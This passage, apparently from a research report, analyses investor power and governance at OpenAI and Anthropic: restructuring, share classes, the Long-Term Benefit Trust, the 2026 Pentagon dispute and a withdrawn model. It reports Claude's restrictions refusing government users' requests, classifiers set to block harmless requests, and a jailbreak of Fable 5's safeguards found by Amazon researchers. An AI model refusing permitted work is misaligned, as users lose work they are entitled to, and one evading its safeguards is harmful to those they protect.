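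The investors' deadline may have helped the regulators. OpenAI needed both states not to object, and by the autumn a long court fight could have cost it SoftBank's $20 billion. The attorneys general could therefore ask for large concessions before OpenAI would have been better off refusing.

### Whether the change weakened a commitment

Before the final agreement, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a public benefit corporation would not, by default, have to put the mission first. The attorneys general secured that duty only for safety and security, and the memorandum doesn't define the limits of those subjects. If OpenAI's directors moved computing power from safety research to a new product, or trained a larger model sooner than planned, they could describe either as a business decision and weigh shareholders' returns. Under the old duty, the mission came first in every decision,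 however the directors described it.

Critics also doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it had to take him back within days. The boards also overlap heavily. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required a second such director within a year, but most of the nonprofit directors who supervise the company can still sit on its board.

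In a statement before the deal closed, OpenAI said the recapitalization would let it raise the capital its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. When the deal closed, OpenAI called the result the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. It had already told Bonta, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that an April 2025 petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions".

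OpenAI was probably right that restructuring would help it raise money. In February 2026 it announced a $110 billion round. SoftBank's share was another $30 billion, this time subject only to "customary closing conditions", according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Enthusiasm for AI may explain part of investors' willingness, but they also no longer had to worry about caps on their returns or an unfinished restructuring.

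Whether the nonprofit gained is less clear. The nonprofit now has a large fortune to spend on charity, but nearly all of it is in OpenAI shares, so its wealth may fall if its safety committee halts an important release. Under the old structure, it stood to receive profits above the caps, which might never have arrived, so a delay would have cost it less in the near term.

On balance, the restructuring weakened OpenAI's general commitment to put its mission first but made a narrower commitment on safety easier to enforce. Not For Private Gain (2026) reached a similar view a year later, calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but accepting that the nonprofit had kept its critical responsibility for safety.

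### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon was the largest investor in the February 2026 round. It agreed to invest $15 billion by 31 March and another $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it had to pay the $35 billion when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could also make this second investment earlier. Its obligation would expire at the end of 2028.

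The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), shows how the triggers worked:

- Once OpenAI gave notice that it had met the milestone, Amazon had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon blacked out the definition of the milestone.
- If OpenAI gave notice of a listing, Amazon had to buy the shares four weeks later, or five business days after OpenAI made its filing public, whichever was later.
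- The commitment would end if the companies terminated a separate agreement on joint products and on offering OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud.

*Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes) reported before the deal that Amazon's investment might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. GeekWire quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was not making "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That suggests Amazon's rights would not end at AGI, as some of Microsoft's once would have, but it doesn't rule out a payment that AGI would trigger.

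A listing condition rewards a company for going public even if it has urgent safety work to finish, and a technical milestone rewards it for reaching a capability quickly. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would have received $35 billion for building the kind of system its founders thought most dangerous, and pausing just before reaching it would have delayed the payment. The public text does not make the payment also depend on a safety evaluation, although the redacted passages might.

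Amazon paid without waiting for a listing. *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (PYMNTS) reports that Amazon had completed the investment by the end of July 2026 and did not say why it had paid the rest. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the remainder in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June. The milestone obliged Amazon to buy everything that remained, so the two separate payments suggest that it bought at least the first batch by choice. However, the contract allowed partial purchases while Amazon waited for legal clearance, and the undisclosed terms may have allowed others.

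Amazon had commercial reasons to pay early. The contract fixed the price at about $688 a share, however much OpenAI's value rose. OpenAI had also agreed to spend a further $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, twice what Amazon was investing.

### The postponed stock-market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Later that month it was reportedly considering a delay until 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, attributed this to Altman's hope for a $1 trillion valuation and described the possible delay as a blow to SoftBank. The latest funding round had valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In August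 the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up.

In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and gave safety as the reason. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He said this was why the company had accepted such a complicated structure. His reasoning makes sense, because public shareholders might respond to a pause by selling, which would lower the value of employees' shares. But OpenAI had been considering the delay for commercial reasons since June, so the delay is weak evidence that safety outweighed money. By September OpenAI also had all of Amazon's $35 billion, so waiting no longer put any of it at risk.

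Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the target was the first half of 2027. OpenAI was also trying to raise more money privately, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors had shown less interest than the company had hoped. OpenAI cut the amount it was seeking from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors can more easily set conditions when a company struggles to find enough of them. California's memorandum protects the nonprofit's control, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from accepting money that depends on a launch date or a sales target.

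## Why Anthropic's strategic investors have no votes

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the public offering had raised $93.5 billion, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and the seven companies' new shares have no votes.

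Having no votes makes it very hard for Anthropic's strategic investors to elect directors who would drop a safety commitment. Instead, the company's seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, choose the directors.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three weeks later, contains the same voting rights.

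| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
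| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

General votes cover matters put to stockholders as a whole, such as shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), the trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the founders' share decides the other three.

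In early October, before the listing, the board still had one director elected by investors with voting preferred stock, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders in September to approve the founders' new voting control. The preferred stockholders therefore gave up the only director they could choose, presumably because they thought the listing was worth more to them.

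*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains some unusual rules for the founders' share. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and they can do so without losing their say over the 50.1%. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

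### What 10% of the stock is worth

A pension fund that owned 10% of all Class A stock would have at most 4.99% of general votes, because Class A as a whole has at most 49.9%. The fund would lose to the founders' 50.1% even if every other Class A holder voted with it. In practice the founders' margin is wider, because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares.

Class N shares carry no general voting rights, however many a company owns. Amazon holds about 1.94 billion shares but has less voting power than someone with one Class A share.

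Amazon gives up less than this suggests, at least for now. If Class N shares voted alongside Class A, Amazon's 14.6% of the company would give it about 7.3% of general votes, and the founders would still win every time. Having no votes would matter more if the founders fell out or left. In a deadlock, the pension fund's 10% of Class A would in effect count for 10% of the deciding vote. Once the founders' share of the votes is gone, Class A holders will have all the general votes and can elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, while Amazon and Google will still have no votes.

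Class N stock generally converts to Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, which gives the buyer votes. Amazon therefore could not gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary. A large sale would spread the Class A votes among more shares but would not change the founders' 50.1%.

Selling is also the main way an investor without votes can protest. Amazon owns about 1.7 times as many shares as were sold in the public offering, and the price would probably fall if it tried to sell many of them quickly. A lower price would hurt Anthropic's founders and employees, who also own stock, and would make it more expensive for the company to raise money. It would also reduce the value of Amazon's remaining shares, which makes a threat to sell less believable.

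### Amazon's and Google's money

At the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all in Class N shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The companies had paid roughly $51 billion in total for the two stakes.

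Amazon made part of its early investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. Its notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, and it has converted only some of them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6%. Amazon may convert notes only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic, and Lichtenberg reports that it chose not to waive this limit for the listing. It has so far taken its converted shares as non-voting stock. If it keeps doing so, it could own nearly a quarter of the company without having a vote.

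Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the stock that Anthropic sold privately at the listing. Google had also promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to Nolan (2026). Amazon had promised up to $20 billion, tied to a separate set of milestones.

Much of this conditional money was still unpaid just before the listing. Google had by then invested about $23 billion in Anthropic in total. Even if all of that counted toward the $40 billion, at least $17 billion remained. Amazon's total was about $18 billion, so at least $2 billion of its conditional money remained.

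A year earlier, the prospect of losing $17 billion might have made Anthropic hesitate to delay a model, but after the listing it had much less reason to worry. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion from the public and private sales, before fees, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in its October filing. Its computing bills over the coming years are still far larger, and it may have to raise more from investors to pay them, but it can now sell stock to thousands of funds that don't also run its data centers.

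Non-voting stock probably suits Amazon and Google as well. Votes can help a competition authority show that one company influences another, and Britain's CMA examined Microsoft's votes in OpenAI for that reason. Some regulators care more about the commercial ties than about votes. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the agency, told Axios in November 2026 that the non-voting stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared.

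### Who could overrule the trust

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four directors. It has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so no investor can replace a trustee through an ordinary shareholder vote. To bypass the trust, an investor would have to change its powers or abolish it.

The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms that the company had not published. Anthropic had described these provisions as a "failsafe" that required large supermajorities of stockholders. The essay argued that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was without knowing how large the supermajorities were and who held the votes.

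The same critic later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. From November 2025, there were two ways to win a stockholder vote to change the trust's powers in the charter:

- Holders of at least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50% of the earliest preferred stock (Series A) and at least 75% of the other voting preferred stock could agree to it.
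- Holders of at least 85% of all voting stock could agree to it, leaving out the trust's own shares.

The first route needed most of the founders' stock. The second did not need it if the founders held less than 15% of the votes, so in theory outside investors could have acted against them. Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock, the kind that Amazon and Google were known to hold. At least 75% of the directors also had to approve, which meant four votes on what was then a five-seat board. Once the trust had elected its three directors, at least two of them would have had to support the change. On these figures, the charter protected the trust better than the first essay had suggested.

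The critic also worried that the company and some groups of stockholders might control the trust through their power to "enforce" it. An update to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* says an independent source told the critic that this power was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. The critic had not confirmed this and remained somewhat suspicious.

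Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trust could appoint.

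The listing shifted power again, this time toward people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. That would help explain why Anthropic created Class E, which gives employees votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' special stock would break ties on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the stockholder supermajority that early critics worried about matters less than an agreement between the founders and employees.

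Without votes, a strategic investor has almost no formal way to influence Anthropic's governance. Amazon cannot choose a trustee or a director, and it has no general vote to use against the trust. It would have to persuade the founders and employees to act on its behalf.

The founders might be willing to overrule the trust's directors, because they own a lot of stock. At the offering price, each founder's 240 million Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, and each would have about $4 billion left after giving away 80%. If the directors halted an important model and the share price fell, the founders would lose money, while the trustees would lose nothing. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in November 2023, and most of them sided with Altman against the board. Anthropic's founders may well behave differently, since they built the trust and have promised to give away most of their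 wealth. The company's filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share has gone, the board will split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms like these slow new shareholders' attempts to take over a board. If the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. But those provisions require the directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and a hostile owner could choose directors who would balance them differently.

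### Influence that needs no vote

Microsoft had no vote on Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 either. Its influence came from the jobs it offered OpenAI's staff and the money and computing power it supplied to the company. Amazon and Google could put similar pressure on Anthropic through their cloud businesses.

Many customers buy Anthropic's Claude models through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. Lichtenberg reports from the final prospectus that these sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's total revenue for those nine months was $33.2 billion, so sales through cloud companies came to more than $14 billion. A cloud company that objected to a new safeguard could promote its own models instead, or be slow to offer Anthropic's next one. Customers could still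 buy directly from Anthropic, but some would not bother.

Anthropic also depends on the same companies for computing power. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Both commitments are take-or-pay, and together they average roughly $27 billion a year. Contracts this large should make it harder for either provider to drop Anthropic. But Anthropic will probably need more computing power than it has ordered, and it warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own needs, or those of other labs they have invested in, first. This risk is real because Anthropic relies on Amazon, which invested $50 billion in OpenAI in 2026. If Amazon could send its next batch of chips to OpenAI, it could put pressure on Anthropic without breaking a contract.

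The cloud companies also benefit from what they learn about the lab. Anthropic's prospectus says that its sales arrangements give them "visibility" into its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and that they may learn things that help them compete. The FTC had already found that at least one cloud company got advance notice of a lab's important decisions. A cloud executive who learns early about a planned delay can object before the lab announces it, when the lab can still change course easily and without outsiders knowing.

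Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once, and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

Amazon and Google together own more than $300 billion of Anthropic's stock, which probably limits how roughly they would treat the company, since cutting off its computing power would reduce the value of their own shares. They also have reason to want Anthropic to avoid a serious accident, which could destroy much of that value. A long pause in development could hurt them too, because they would lose sales of Claude while the shares fell. They therefore have reason to support safety measures that are cheap or that prevent a visible disaster, but much less reason to support measures that hold back revenue for months.

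The founders have warned investors that they may accept such losses. In a letter with the prospectus, they said they might move more slowly to make Anthropic's systems safer, even if competitors gained. Vonk notes that their example was a model Anthropic initially held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. The letter does not oblige Anthropic to slow down, but shareholders would find it harder to complain later that they had not been warned. Mowshowitz was less impressed by the October filing as a whole, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

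### Whether the trust is a safety body

The trust's stated purpose is broad: to help make sure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees' backgrounds support this view. In October 2026 the trust had four members:

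- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

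The trustees have experience with large institutions, and some have experience in national security. None is known mainly for research on AI safety. They can hire advisers and learn the subject, but they may find it harder to challenge Anthropic's own researchers on whether a test was adequate.

The trust's formal powers are also better suited to governance than to stopping a release. According to loops, it must receive advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But no published rule lets it halt a release, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release itself. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were two of the trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If Anthropic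 skipped a promised test, the trust could press these directors to act or replace them, but by then the model might already be on sale.

Despite Mowshowitz's criticism, the trust could still help Anthropic resist investor pressure. A supplier that wanted Anthropic to drop a commitment would benefit from friendly directors, and trustees who judge people well could keep them off the board. But the trust can only do that if it fills its seats. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie.

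## Anthropic's backers in the 2026 Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with it. Anthropic's largest backers wanted to protect their investments but also to keep the government as a customer.

### Two limits on military use

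Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that today's models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary and offered to help improve them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

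Both limits were in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides discussed using Claude more widely. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two limits.

### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

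Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Hegseth signed a formal determination a few days later, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The notice was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it covered Claude only when a customer used it as a direct part of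 a Pentagon contract.

### What investors asked for

Investors were already trying to calm the dispute. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, published on 4 March, drew on seven people who knew about their talks with Anthropic. Amodei had discussed the matter with major backers, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had also contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors were approaching people they knew in the Trump administration. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

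Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when it came up in a meeting with Hegseth, citing two people briefed on the encounter. Jassy had financial reasons to speak up, since Amazon held a stake in Anthropic and Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. But Amazon also sells to the government. In June, it was nonetheless willing to raise its own concern about Anthropic with the White House.

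The account of the meeting is second-hand and doesn't suggest that Jassy argued against Anthropic. Other backers kept quiet in public, for reasons that had little to do with the restrictions. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration further, and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. Amazon and Nvidia could object less visibly through their trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, which wrote, without naming Anthropic, to express concern about using the designation in "a procurement dispute".

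Smaller investors disagreed more openly. For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) spoke to six people who had invested in the company. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views on surveillance and weapons but thought it had to be realistic about adversaries with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not. One of the six had already sold. None of them could speak for Amazon or Google, and Mathews expected the largest investors' views to matter more than those of the roughly 270 others.

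An investor could ask Anthropic to settle without asking it to drop the restrictions, and might be satisfied with a politer tone, an orderly handover to another supplier, or a government promise not to punish the company. The evidence suggests that backers made this milder request. None of these reports describes a backer telling Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Tohme came closest, but he was giving a reporter his opinion. Some of the investors in Reuters' report thought Amodei could not give in without alienating employees and customers.

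A settlement could have weakened Anthropic's restrictions without removing them. Sam Altman said OpenAI's deal also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy". If Anthropic had signed a contract that only restated current law, the government could have kept buying Americans' data and analyzing it with Claude, which Amodei objected to. Investors who wanted the dispute over might have accepted such wording, but there is no public evidence that any of them proposed it.

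### The cloud companies' narrow reading

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a contract. Microsoft is a major government contractor, and Anthropic had first handled classified information through Amazon's cloud. If the cloud companies had obeyed the announcement literally, they would have had to stop providing Anthropic's computing power and stop selling Claude, which would have cost Anthropic a large part of its revenue.

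Microsoft, Google and Amazon read the Pentagon's ban narrowly. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Microsoft kept Claude in its office software, its GitHub coding service and its AI Foundry for everyone except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon kept selling Claude through their clouds, including Amazon's GovCloud, which serves government customers. Some defense contractors told their employees to switch to other models, but other businesses could see that three of the country's largest technology companies thought it was legal to keep using Claude, which probably reassured customers more than Anthropic's own statements did.

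On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft also filed a brief asking a judge to suspend the designation temporarily. According to the Associated Press (2026), Microsoft said that American AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance "or start a war without human control". The condition about war is weaker than Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons, because it does not rule out weapons that choose their own targets in a war that humans started.

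Microsoft supported Anthropic more openly than its other backers did, but its brief also shows a commercial interest. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), Microsoft said a pause would spare it and other technology companies from having to immediately change what they sold the Pentagon. It thought the best outcome was a "negotiated resolution" and cited OpenAI's deal as a sign that one was possible.

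Lima-Strong and Hendrix describe briefs that companies filed in March, but none from Amazon or Google, both of which Anthropic's court papers listed as affiliates. Gizmodo reported that nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in a personal capacity. TechNet announced that it had filed a brief with three other trade groups, including the council that represents Amazon and Nvidia. In April, according to Chambers, a group of "values-led investors" supported Anthropic in a second case, in Washington. The investors named on that court's docket include the Nathan Cummings Foundation but none of Anthropic's largest backers.

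### A small contract and a large risk

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the revenue from the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. That was about half of one percent of Anthropic's total revenue, which was running at about $19 billion a year in early March, according to Reuters.

The larger risk was that other customers would leave. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were putting projects on hold. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists losses that Anthropic's executives reported in March:

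- One customer paused a $15 million deal.
- Two financial firms refused to close deals worth $80 million in total unless they could cancel whenever they liked.
- Another customer cut a $10 million deal in half.
- Anthropic lowered its forecast of annual public-sector revenue for 2026 from more than $500 million to about $350 million.

The three business items add up to about $100 million. The executives thought the total could reach billions of dollars, at least ten times the value of the Pentagon agreement, if contractors broadly cut ties.

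Anthropic later said that the designation had cost it billions, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was suing at the time, which gave it a reason to claim a high figure, and nobody can observe the sales it would otherwise have made. Its revenue still grew to $17 billion in the latest quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year, or about three and a half times the rate in early March. That growth would have been very unlikely if Amazon, Google and Microsoft had stopped selling Claude and renting computers to Anthropic.

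### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled one designation illegal, and in September an appeals court ruled the other lawful. Both rulings stand for now because they cover separate designations.

| | San Francisco trial court | Washington, D.C. appeals court |
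|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures while the case continues | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| What is still open | The government's appeal against the March order, as of October | Anthropic's request of 13 October for a rehearing by the full court |

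In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on AI. She canceled the first designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. The government is still appealing her earlier order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

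The majority in Washington found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges took seriously Hegseth's fear that a model might shut down during a military operation. Lin, who saw the risk differently, had discussed one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that it involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

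The two rulings differ more in their reasoning than in their practical effects. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including any that contractors work on, and Lin accepted that it was free to choose another supplier. But it cannot stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work or from renting computers to Anthropic. This could change. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

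### Why the restrictions survived

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand before any court had ruled and before Hegseth had carried out his threat. The courts and the cloud companies therefore help explain why Anthropic could keep refusing, but not why it refused in the first place. The cloud companies mattered before the courts did, because nearly a month passed between Hegseth's announcement and Lin's first order. When the Washington court let the second designation stand in April, Anthropic was losing Pentagon work but little of its other business, and it still did not give in.

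Investors' lack of votes probably mattered less. Amazon and Google held non-voting stock and could not have replaced Amodei, but there are no reports that they wanted to. Investors could more realistically have threatened to withhold money, but that threat would have been weak in March because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. The company still needed their goodwill, however, for its planned stock-market listing.

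Support from staff and customers gave investors a reason not to push harder. After the refusal, Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic reported a record number of new users. Investors also feared that abandoning the restrictions might alienate employees. OpenAI's employees had defeated their board in November 2023 by threatening to leave, but at Anthropic the same kind of pressure favored keeping a commitment. This is limited evidence against Hermle and Leicht's prediction that funders will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, because keeping this commitment may have been the more profitable choice.

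The cloud companies' own interests were probably the main reason the dispute did little harm to Anthropic in the first weeks. They were protecting their sales, and in some cases their shareholdings, more than Anthropic's restrictions. Microsoft stopped offering Claude to the Pentagon as soon as its lawyers thought the rule required it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not defend Anthropic when he had the chance. If the government had made Amazon's military contracts depend on dropping Anthropic altogether, and the courts had allowed it, Amazon would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, both large customers.

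## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's backers mostly wanted the company to settle. In June 2026 one of them, Amazon, raised a safety problem. Its researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, and Andy Jassy told the Treasury secretary about it. The next day the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model.

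### From release to withdrawal

By April Anthropic had developed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations, including Amazon, so they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards to prevent everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

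These safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a "safety margin". It said at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards.

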